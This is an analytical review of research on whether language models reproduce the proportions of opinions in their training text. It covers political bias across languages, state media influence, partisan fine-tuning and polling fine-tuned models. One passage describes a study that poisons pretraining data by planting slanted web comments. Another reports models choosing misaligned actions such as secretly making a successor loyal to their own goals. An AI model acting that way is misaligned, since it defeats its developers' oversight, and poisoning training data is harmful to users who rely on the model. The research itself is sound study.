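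There is less evidence for text. Krestnikov's networks reproduced an even split between two consistent camps almost exactly, but an even split has no majority to exaggerate. LeBrun and colleagues found that networks give rare sentences too little probability. This suggests one way a text model could exaggerate a majority view, since the minority view may be expressed in rarer wording.

### Political figures in six languages

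In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) studied associations with named people. They selected 3,991 politically relevant figures who had Wikipedia summaries in all six official UN languages. In late 2024 they asked 19 models simply to describe each person, in each of the six languages the model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how positively the person was portrayed on a five-point scale. They also checked the descriptions against Wikipedia to make sure the model knew who the person was.

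The researchers labeled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for environmentalism or for a strong central state, and compared the average ratings for each tag. The ratings varied with the language of the prompt. In English, French and Spanish, models were relatively favorable to advocates of human rights, equality and minority groups. In Chinese, they were relatively favorable to supporters of the Chinese state and very negative about its critics. In Russian, they favored figures critical of the West.

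The developer's location mattered too. The researchers compared models from Chinese companies, prompted in Chinese, with models from American companies, prompted in English. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people the American models rated more favorably, while Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders dominated the list of those the Chinese models rated more favorably.

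We would expect such differences if models learn associations from text, because people describe these figures differently in Chinese than in English. But language cannot explain all of the results. Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini was more favorable than the others to figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. Buyl and colleagues suggest that developers' choices also matter, including how they select text and post-train the models. The researchers did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little. They also subtracted the overall averages before comparing languages and regions, so the results show which figures a model rates relatively well, not what share of writers admire them.

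Government regulation is another possible explanation for the opinions a model expresses. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model may avoid criticizing a leader whatever its training text contained.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, avoided this problem by testing an American model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It answered political questions about China more favorably in Chinese than in English, and Chinese regulation of AI companies is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers also studied 37 countries that were each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. When prompted in a country's language, commercial models portrayed its government more favorably if the state had tighter control of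 the media.

Waight and colleagues checked whether government material could have reached the models by searching the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public training collection. They looked for long overlaps with about 730,000 articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents matched, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from the articles, widely used commercial models produced the rest in between 3% and almost 10% of cases.

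Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had copied much of the material. A model trained on these pages would learn the views of a few officials in proportion to how often websites repeated them. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results has other possible explanations. In particular, ordinary people who write in Chinese may view China more favorably than people who write in English.

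### Political stances in three training collections

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, updated 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues directly compared political stances in models with those in their training text. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose training texts overlap as little as possible. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from the main Olmo collection and 200,000 from most of the others. They left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded non-English pages.

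Two language models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document as left- or right-leaning, that label counted, and if the two gave opposite leanings, Gemma's label counted. Neutral documents included nonpolitical and centrist ones.

| Training text | Use | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
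|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pre-training | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pre-training | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Demonstrations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preferences | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The left-to-right ratios could be too low, because the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles in a set of human-labeled news but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Errors on neutral pages could also distort the counts. RefinedWeb's sample contained about 186,000 documents labeled neutral, and mislabeling 1% of that many would create more than 1,800 false political documents, compared with the 2,676 labeled right-leaning.

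As a check, Ceron and colleagues took the three collections that recorded web addresses and looked at which news sites the political documents came from. Among documents from sites with a known leaning, 80 to 86% came from left-leaning sites. This mostly reflects the mix of large news sites, since 74 of the 94 most-visited American outlets on the researchers' list (79%) counted as left-leaning.

A document's general leaning doesn't show its position on a particular policy, so the team also used GPT-5.4 mini to label documents' stances on eight policies. The left tends to support four of them: a larger welfare state, international cooperation, environmental protection, and a liberal society (civil rights and equality for minorities). The right tends to support the other four: free markets, budget restraint, limits on migration, and law and order. The score for each policy was the number of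 supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two, so it is 1 if every document with a stance supports the policy and −1 if every one opposes it.

The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They combined six wordings of each statement with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination at temperature 1, giving 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers for each issue on the same scale from −1 to 1.

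The text and the models mostly leaned the same way. Both tended to support the four policies associated with the left and to oppose free markets, budget restraint and limits on migration. Stances in both were weakest on law and order. Across the eight issues, the Olmo base model's scores correlated at 0.92 with those of its main training text and at 0.91 with those of the text from late pre-training. Falcon's scores correlated at 0.88 with those of RefinedWeb, and those of three post-trained versions of Olmo correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with those of post-training text. The average correlation across all seven comparisons was 0.88.

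Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant. The correlation's 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.93, which is compatible with no relationship or with one as strong as Olmo's. Pythia also often gave invalid answers.

### What a correlation across eight issues can show

Each of these correlations is based on only eight data points, so it must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.99 for the Olmo base model and its main training text. The average of 0.88 across the seven comparisons does not solve this problem, because five of them involve versions of Olmo.

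The choice of issues makes a high correlation easier to reach. The left supports four of the policies and opposes the other four, so a text and a model that both lean left will tend to score high on the same four issues and low on the rest. Their scores will then correlate strongly even if the model's stances differ from the text's in most other respects.

A high correlation also does not show that a model learned from its own training text. The four pre-training collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Two sets of scores that similar must have nearly the same correlation with any third set. Since Falcon's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, its correlation with the Pile must be between 0.83 and 0.92, even though Pythia, not Falcon, was trained on the Pile. By the same reasoning, the Olmo base model's correlation with the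 Pile must be at least about 0.75.

Ceron and colleagues chose collections with little overlap so that shared documents could not explain the results, but different documents can still express the same mix of views. The researchers acknowledge that their correlations don't establish that changing the text would change the models. The results are equally consistent with each model having learned its stances from its own text and with the models having learned the general leaning of English writing on the web, which nearly any large collection would contain.

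A more demanding test would compare the models on the issues where the collections differ. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from both Olmo collections on international cooperation and free markets. If models reflect the opinions in their training text, Pythia and Falcon should differ from Olmo in the same direction on those issues in particular. The test would still be weak because there are only three families of models, and one of them often failed to answer.

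A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model's shares match the text's. The table below gives the share of RefinedWeb documents that support each policy, counting only documents that took a side. It also gives the shares for two imaginary models, one with stances half as strong as the text's and one that always sides with the majority.

| Policy | RefinedWeb: support (%) | Half-strength model (%) | Majority model (%) |
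|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 68 | 59 | 100 |
| International cooperation | 61 | 55 | 100 |
| Environmental protection | 79 | 65 | 100 |
| Liberal society | 76 | 63 | 100 |
| Law and order | 43 | 47 | 0 |
| Free markets | 26 | 38 | 0 |
| Budget restraint | 29 | 40 | 0 |
| Limits on migration | 46 | 48 | 0 |
| Correlation with RefinedWeb | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average error (points) | 0 | 9 | 32 |

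The half-strength model has a perfect correlation, but its shares are off by nine points on average. The majority model never produces a minority view and is off by 32 points, yet its correlation of 0.91 is higher than Falcon's. A correlation across issues therefore does not distinguish a model that reproduces the proportions from one that loses them completely.

Comparing the percentages directly would not solve the problem either, because they measure opinions on different questions. The researchers labeled the documents for their stance on a broad policy, but asked the models about specific European proposals. Someone can favor a larger welfare state and still oppose three days of free childcare.

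### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) has 32 data points instead of eight, and compares models with the public as well as with text. It uses a survey that asked Americans about issues in 32 US Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 answers on each. One question was whether states can prohibit in-person religious gatherings during a pandemic. The Court ruled that they cannot, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

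The researchers asked eight post-trained models the same questions, using six prompt formats and sampling five answers to each at temperature 1. To measure the views in the training text, they searched five public training collections for keywords and the names of the parties. They had to leave out long documents, keeping mostly those under 4,000 words. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of human annotators.

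Two post-trained models from an earlier Olmo generation had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, the collection their developers used for pre-training. Xu and colleagues compared these with the models' correlations with the survey using the Williams test, which is designed for two correlations that share a variable. Both models correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with the survey responses of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

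The results for the other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training text, and 0.48 with Democrats' answers, but the difference was not significant. The multilingual model BLOOMZ had no significant correlation with the collections that resemble its training text. T0 had a significant correlation only with the public as a whole, but that correlation was not significantly higher than its correlations with the text collections.

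Xu and colleagues conclude that models reflect their training text more than they reflect surveyed opinion. This is plausible for Olmo, but again the results don't show that the match depends on a model's own training text. Every model except BLOOMZ and T0 correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third collection called OSCAR. These models included GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose developers have not disclosed their training text. GPT-4o also matched all three collections significantly more closely than it matched any surveyed group. The study can distinguish web text from survey answers, but the three collections are too similar for it to separate their influences.

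Using Llama 3 70B to rate the documents may also have raised some of the correlations, since it was one of the tested models. If its ratings of ambiguous documents tended to lean toward its own views, the text would seem to agree with it and with any other model that had similar views.

Even a perfect correlation in this study would not have tested the proportion claim, because the researchers averaged the ratings of the documents for each case. If every document mildly supports a decision, with a rating of 4, the average is the same as if three-quarters strongly support it and a quarter strongly oppose it. A model that reproduced the first collection would hardly ever object to the decision, while one that reproduced the second would object a quarter of the time. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would have to count the documents on each side of a question and then sample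 the model with prompts that resemble those documents.

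## Experiments that change the training text

If a model describes the mayor with hostility and its training text contains many hostile posts about the mayor, the posts may have caused the hostility, or the model may have learned it elsewhere. The correlations that Ceron and colleagues found could not separate these possibilities, but an experiment can. The researcher trains two copies of a model with the same settings, on the same documents in the same order, except that one copy gets neutral posts in place of the hostile ones. If the copies' descriptions of the mayor differ by more than chance variation between training runs, the posts caused the difference.

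*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test the effects of changing a model's training text without repeating all of its training. The method requires copies of the model saved partway through training and the text that came next. A researcher chooses a behavior, finds the documents that might produce it, edits them, and reruns that stretch of training from a saved copy. To study gender stereotypes, for example, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. They define a causal effect as a measurable change in behavior after such an edit. This definition allows for other causes, and in their experiments the documents they selected did not fully explain the models' abilities and biases.

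Many researchers instead fine-tune a finished model, which takes much less compute. Fine-tuning on almost any text can change a model's answers, so they also need to fine-tune on a comparison text without the slant. These experiments can show that text changes a model's stance, but not whether its samples have the right proportion of opinions, because the model keeps much of what it learned before. If its original text was 70% favorable to the mayor and the new text is entirely hostile, nobody knows what share of its samples should be favorable.

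### Partisan news and social media

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six collections of text of about the same size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and nonpolitical communities. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful content. They then trained two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), further on each collection.

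The political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, was used to measure the results. It gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. A higher economic score is further to the right, and a higher social score is more conservative. RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a response, and another program judged whether the response agreed with the statement.

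Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64, on a 20-point scale. Feng and colleagues also divided the texts at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Models trained on the later text were mostly further from the center.

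Feng and colleagues suspected that the shifts were small because the models had seen too little partisan text, so they trained RoBERTa on more of it and for longer. Its economic score stayed near the center, and its social score never came close to either extreme. We can't tell whether this counts against the proportion claim, because we don't know what a model that copied the posts faithfully would score. The team did not measure how many of the posts agreed with each of the 62 statements. They also acknowledge criticisms of the test, including vague statements and unclear scoring.

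Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, collected two thousand freely written sentences from each model, beginning with "We are" or "They are". They used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, then compared the odds of a negative sentence after each opening (the number of negative sentences divided by the number of others). In human-written sentences from four large web collections, these odds were 1.69 times as high after "They are" as after "We are".

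Hu and colleagues further trained GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. This raised the odds of a "They are" sentence being negative from 1.82 to 6.5 times the odds for a "We are" sentence. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative both before and after this training, the negative share of its "They are" sentences rises from 31% to 62%. A Republican version of GPT-2 generated the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

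Partisan tweets differ from ordinary web text in many ways, any of which could have caused the change in bias. Hu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 seven times on versions of the same tweets. One version was complete, and the other six kept half or none of the positive sentences about the writer's own group, the negative sentences about other groups, or both. Removing all of either kind reduced the biases, and removing all of both kinds brought them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower. This is good evidence that those sentences, and not some other feature of Twitter, produced most of the change.

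Removing half of them made much less difference, and the biases stayed at similar levels. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training text should have changed a lot. If 60 of 100 sentences about the other side are hostile, discarding half of the hostile ones halves the odds, from 60:40 to 30:40. GPT-2 may have learned some of the hostility from the remaining tweets, which can express the same feelings in sentences the filter did not count.

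### State media, planted comments and stories about AI

The government-scripted articles that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web text could affect a model in the same way. To test this, they trained Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese, on up to 64,000 more Chinese documents. One version got government-scripted news articles. Another got unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date. A third got random Chinese web pages from neither group. All three then went through the same English-language post-training.

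The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China and counted how often its answer was more favorable to the government than the original model's. All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, so a test without comparison texts would have overstated the effect of the scripting. The scripted articles had the largest effect. After 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" by saying no and calling China a democracy. The version trained on random web pages still said that China was an autocracy.

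The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. This fits the team's finding that GPT-3.5 was more favorable to China in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared its answers after they were translated into one language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favorable 75.3% of the time, but were about evenly split on questions about other subjects.

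A figure of 80% in such a comparison means that the model gave the warmer answer 80% of the time, not that 80% of its answers praise the government. If every answer became slightly warmer, the model would win every comparison even if none of its answers was favorable. The result shows the direction of the change and how little text it takes. Waight and colleagues also say they don't know how closely their extra training resembles the way companies train commercial models.

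People outside government can put slanted text on the web too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in public comments and estimated that it would reach a cleaned training collection from about 0.13% of crawled pages. That share is small, but it is larger than Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern collection, which is 0.067%.

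They then trained models from scratch on web text mixed with a very small amount of slanted questions and answers that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. To test a model, they took new statements, swapped the two company names to make a second version of each, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. The table shows how often that was the version favoring the promoted company.

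| Slanted share of training text | Smallest model, 65 million parameters (%) | Largest model, 1.3 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.001% | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| 0.01% | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| 0.1% | 73.9 | 71.5 |

The smallest model's preference grew with each increase in the share of slanted text, but the largest model's leveled off, gaining only 0.3 points when the share rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. Part of the difference between the models at the lowest share arose because Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text. A share of 0.001% was about 26,000 slanted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

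Few web pages discuss whether pilots prefer Boeing to Airbus, so the planted sentences may have been most of what the models read on that subject, even though they made up only a thousandth of the training text. If so, their large effect is consistent with models reproducing the proportions in their text. Graf and colleagues did not count the competing sentences, so this explanation remains a guess. Post-training on ordinary demonstrations removed most of the effect, leaving the largest model two to three points above one that had seen no slanted text.

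In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, to test whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. One was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers wanted, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's goals. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained after most text about AI had been filtered out.

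They also trained two models on ordinary web text plus invented documents about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The model trained on documents about misbehaving systems chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved systems. On a separate set of questions that the invented documents didn't cover, the figures were 40% and 6%, compared with 40% for a model trained only on ordinary text. The documents about well-behaved systems therefore reduced misaligned choices even in situations they didn't cover, while those about misbehaving systems had no effect there.

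The two sets of documents were almost the same size, so simple mixing can't explain both results. Suppose the ordinary text counts as 100 units, of which 45 are misaligned. Adding 12 misaligned units would raise the misaligned share to 51%, but it would take 400 well-behaved units to lower it to 9%. Some of this mismatch may come from the test, which records which action a model chooses but not by what margin, but the amount of added text is still a poor guide to the size of its effect.

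### From reactions to the belief behind them

People often reveal an opinion without stating it. A resident who thinks the mayor is a crook may never say so in writing, but may assume the worst about every new road contract. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can acquire a belief from such reactions alone. They studied beliefs about oneself, using the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioral therapy. In this theory, a single core belief shapes how people react to events, what they notice, how they explain what happened and whether they try to cope.

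The researchers chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their positive opposites. For each belief, they used GPT-4o to write about 343 short replies to questions about everyday situations. The questions, such as "What went through your mind?", asked only for an immediate reaction. The situations were the same for all six beliefs, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers then trained six versions of each of ten post-trained open models, one version per belief. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

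The test was a questionnaire of 96 clinician-written situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters who had not seen the answer key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice. They analyzed five types of question, or levels, that the training had not covered: descriptions of oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, what a person notices or remembers, and explanations of events.

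Before training, the models chose the belief in question 16.7% of the time on average. Afterward, they chose it 31 to 41% of the time on the untrained levels. The rise ranged from 14.4 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model to 23.9 in the largest Llama model, and it appeared on all five levels in all ten models.

Wu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Training in general was not responsible, because versions trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations chose each belief less often than versions trained on that belief. The models had not memorized the answers either. No test reply appeared in the training text, and there was still a rise of 15 points on the one-third of questions whose answers least resembled that text.

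A general shift toward gloomy or cheerful replies explained only part of the change. When a model chose a reply with the right mood, it picked the trained belief 46 to 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The one exception was training on "unlovable" replies, which raised the choice of "worthless" replies by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" ones by only 9.5. The clinicians had also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

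The effects extended to unrelated tasks. The researchers gave the "incapable" and "capable" versions factual questions that both could answer correctly. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" versions chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. A model can therefore learn something much broader than the sentences it was trained on, which supports the acquisition claim. A researcher who counts only explicit statements of an opinion in a training text may also miss a lot of the text a model learns it from.

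The size of the rise also depended on how the researchers presented the reactions. In one Llama model, it was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. If the same is true of ordinary training text, a quoted opinion affects a model less than a directly expressed one.

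Although every reply in a training set reflected the same belief, the models chose that belief less than half the time, even on questions about immediate reactions. A few hundred short replies evidently did not replace what the models had learned before. Wu and colleagues also added other replies to one model's training text. The model's preference for the target belief fell more when the added replies expressed a different belief than when they were neutral, so competing text had a larger effect than dilution alone.

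### Setting the ratio of conflicting claims

To test the proportion claim most directly, a researcher would write posts about an invented mayor and train several copies of a model on them, with 90% favorable posts for one copy, 70% for the next, and so on down to 10%. The researcher would then sample a thousand new posts from each copy and compare the share of favorable posts with the share in that copy's training text. Few researchers have done anything like this, and the closest experiments use invented facts or mathematics instead of opinions.

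Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, varied how often three models saw competing facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. They used five doses, from 0 to 1, and measured how far a fact tilted the model toward one person in the pair. The tilt grew with the dose in all three models, but about ten times as fast in a Ministral model (slope 0.531) as in a Llama model (slope 0.054). The ratio of competing facts in the text was therefore not enough to predict the size of a model's preference.

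The style of a text also affects how strongly it influences a model. *Formality is Favored* reports that models trained on conflicting biographies tend to favor the more formal version. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) used small training sets of 100 passages about animal welfare. Passages with moral judgments shifted the models more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios did. Counting the posts for and against the mayor could therefore be misleading if one side writes more formally, or if one side makes moral judgments while the other only describes events.

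Krestnikov came closest to the ideal design. Besides testing an even split of correct and wrong solutions, Krestnikov trained networks with 86 million parameters on text that gave two or four wrong solutions for every correct one, where each wrong solution had its own random error. The table compares these results with those from the even splits and Andreas's toy encyclopedia. Andreas's figures are shares of sampled articles, and Krestnikov's are shares of probability.

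| Experiment | Share in the training text (%) | Share from the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas: three types of author | 33 / 33 / 33 | 31 / 33 / 36 |
| Krestnikov: correct solution against one consistent false rule | 50 | 49 |
| Correct solution against one random error | 50 | 56 |
| Correct solution against two random errors | 33 | 45 |
| Correct solution against four random errors | 20 | 36 |

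Each time the share of correct solutions in the training text fell, the probability the model gave them also fell, but by less. At a ratio of one correct solution to four wrong ones, the correct solution's probability was 16 points higher than its share of the text, or 11 points higher when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Wrong solutions together had 64% of the probability, but this was split among several different errors, so the correct solution could still be the most likely single answer.

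With the ratio fixed at one to one, the result still depended on how predictable the wrong solutions were. When one digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the networks could learn the pattern, and the correct solution's share was only 43 to 45% in the larger networks, well below its share against random errors. Krestnikov could not tell whether the networks had moved toward the wrong solutions or had just become less certain about the arithmetic.

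Krestnikov also made the consistent false rule more common than the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the networks gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. These percentages are shares of pairs, so they don't measure how closely the networks' probabilities matched the proportions in the training text. A network that gave the false solution a probability of exactly 60% on every problem would give it the higher probability in 100% of pairs.

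The same limitation applies to Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the paragraphs were true, and the other half had names replaced consistently, with "Japan" for every "France". The networks preferred the true version in 46 to 49% of pairs, so they showed no overall preference for the truth. That fits the even split in their training text, but networks that strongly favored the true version in some pairs and the false one in others could produce a similar result.

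The nearest equivalent for political text is *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), which studied chains of models that learn from text written by earlier models. The researchers compared the average political lean of the original tweets with that of the tweets at the end of a chain. The share of perfectly neutral tweets rose steadily along the chain, though the tweets stayed on political subjects. The researchers suggest that the models tended to avoid strong political statements and also drifted somewhat to the left. Small errors add up along a chain, so one round of training should distort the mix of views less.

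Experiments on political text have shown that changing the training text changes a model's stance, usually in the expected direction and often more strongly when more of the new text is used. So far, the proportions of opinions in a model's samples have closely matched those in its training text only when the text was artificial and each side was consistent enough for the model to predict.

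## Models trained on one community's text and then polled

A town's online forum may contain thousands of posts but hardly any about whether residents would accept a new bus lane. Some researchers have tried to fill such gaps by fine-tuning a model on everything a community wrote and then polling it. Their studies come closest to testing the proportion claim on real opinions, because the researchers know whose text they used and can count the opinions in it. Feng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also trained models on partisan text, but they measured how far the text shifted the models' opinions, not whether the models expressed each opinion in the right proportion.

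### Restaurant reviews

Reviews make a convenient test because each comes with the customer's rating, from one to five stars. In *Polling Latent Opinions*, Feldman and colleagues drew on about 1.8 million Yelp reviews of restaurants serving American food. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019), which has 117 million parameters.

They first trained models on data without review text. Each line contained only a review's star rating and how many times readers had voted it useful, funny or cool. They used 6,000 to 200,000 lines and compared the numbers the models generated with the real ones. The correlation was 0.36 after 6,000 lines, 0.86 after 25,000 and 0.99 after 100,000. Counting the ratings in 6,000 lines would typically give each rating's share to within a percentage point, so fine-tuning was an inefficient way to learn these shares.

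The team then trained a model on 50,000 full reviews, each followed by its rating, and generated 10,000 new ones from the prompt "review:". They discarded those that ran too long to reach a rating, which left 9,228. The distribution of stars in these correlated with the real one at 0.996. GPT-2 without the extra training needed a longer prompt asking for a typical Yelp review, and its correlation was only 0.48.

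However, the correlation can be this high even when the shares differ, as they did here. A sentiment classifier labeled 6,926 of the generated reviews (75%) positive, compared with 66% of 10,000 real reviews. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. The 772 discarded reviews can't explain all of it either, since the positive share would still have been 69% if they had all been negative. The gap also isn't just a quirk of the classifier, because the generated reviews had higher star ratings too, with an overall average of 3.98 stars compared with 3.71 for the real ones, as implied by the averages the team reported for positive and negative reviews.

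The model did far worse on a specific subject. Of the 75 real reviews containing the phrase "no vegetarian options", the classifier labeled 59 negative, and only 13 had four or five stars. When the team started reviews with "No vegetarian options", the model wrote mostly positive ones, and their star distribution had a correlation of −0.63 with that of the real reviews. The team had to open with three sentences of abuse, including "The food is crap", to get overwhelmingly one-star reviews.

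### Right in total, wrong on the question

The 75% figure is an overall share of all reviews. The share of positive reviews among those that mention missing vegetarian options is a conditional share. As with the town's two neighborhoods, a model can get the overall share right and the conditional shares badly wrong. An error about a rare kind of review hardly affects the overall share.

For example, 1% of reviews might complain about vegetarian options. If 20% of these reviews and 66.5% of all others are positive, the overall share is 66%. A model that made 66% of its reviews positive whatever the prompt would match this total, but it would be 46 points too high on vegetarian options. An otherwise accurate model that reversed the split for vegetarian options, making 80% of those reviews positive, would raise the total by only 0.6 points.

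Training does little to correct such an error. In this example, learning the right share for the vegetarian reviews would lower the model's loss by about 0.45 nats on each of them, or 0.0045 nats averaged over all reviews. A review of 100 tokens with a loss of 3 nats each has a total loss of 300 nats, so almost any other improvement in the model's prose would reduce the loss more.

Feldman and colleagues tried training the model on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, but its response to "No vegetarian options" was still much too positive. Balancing the ratings makes bad reviews more common, but the model still has to learn which remarks go with them. They suspected that many openings led the model to a good review and few led it to a bad one. They also noted that language models of the time often ignored words such as "not".

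Training five models, one for each star rating, on 50,000 reviews apiece gave better results. The balance of positive and negative text in these models' responses to the vegetarian prompts closely followed the balance in real reviews with the same rating, with a correlation of 0.9997. But this is an easier task, because a model trained only on one-star reviews will produce negative text whatever the prompt. To learn what customers in general think of restaurants without vegetarian options, a researcher would have to mix the five models' output in the right proportions. Of the real reviews with that phrase, 28% had one star and 32% had two, but the poll was supposed to discover those proportions.

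The team also tested whether a model can answer a question that its community never discussed. They removed every review containing "vegetarian options" from the training text and trained new single-rating models. When prompted about vegetarian options, the three-star model produced 38% positive reviews, compared with 40% in real three-star reviews that used the phrase. The two figures are close, but the team did not report the figure for three-star reviews in general. If that is also around 40%, the model could have matched the real reviews without having learned anything about vegetarian food.

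### Republican and Democratic tweets

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared models of two political communities with a national survey. They classed American Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They fine-tuned two GPT-2 models, one per party, each on 4.76 million tweets from that party's users. All the tweets were posted before the survey began on April 10, 2020. In the survey, 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as labor unions and big business, from 0 to 100.

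For each of these 30 items, the researchers generated 1,000 tweets from each model at temperature 1, with openings such as "Joe Biden is the". A classifier scored each tweet as negative, neutral or positive, and the model with the higher average score counted as warmer. With the best of four openings, the models matched the survey on which party was warmer for 97.3% of the items, averaged over five runs.

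A simple keyword search did almost as well. The researchers found the tweets that mentioned each person's surname or each group, averaged their sentiment and got 93.3% of the items right. With 30 items, the two methods differ by about one item. Accuracy averaged 92.3% across the four openings, so the advantage over the search also depends on picking the right opening. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model not trained on these tweets, also got 93.3% with its best opening when the prompt began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican".

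The test is also coarse. Republicans in the survey gave Donald Trump an average rating of 78, and Democrats gave him 18. The models pass on Trump if the Republican model's tweets about him are even slightly more favorable than the Democratic model's, whatever share of them is favorable. The parties' average ratings differed by more than ten points on 25 of the 30 items. The fine-tuned models missed one item, "White people", where the ratings differed by six points.

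In some cases the models evidently learned the opinions in their training tweets, but those opinions differed from the public's. Both models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, highly among the 16 public figures. When the researchers ranked the figures by the sentiment of the real tweets, Yang came first on the Democratic side and third on the Republican side, but in the survey he ranked 11th among Democrats and eighth among Republicans.

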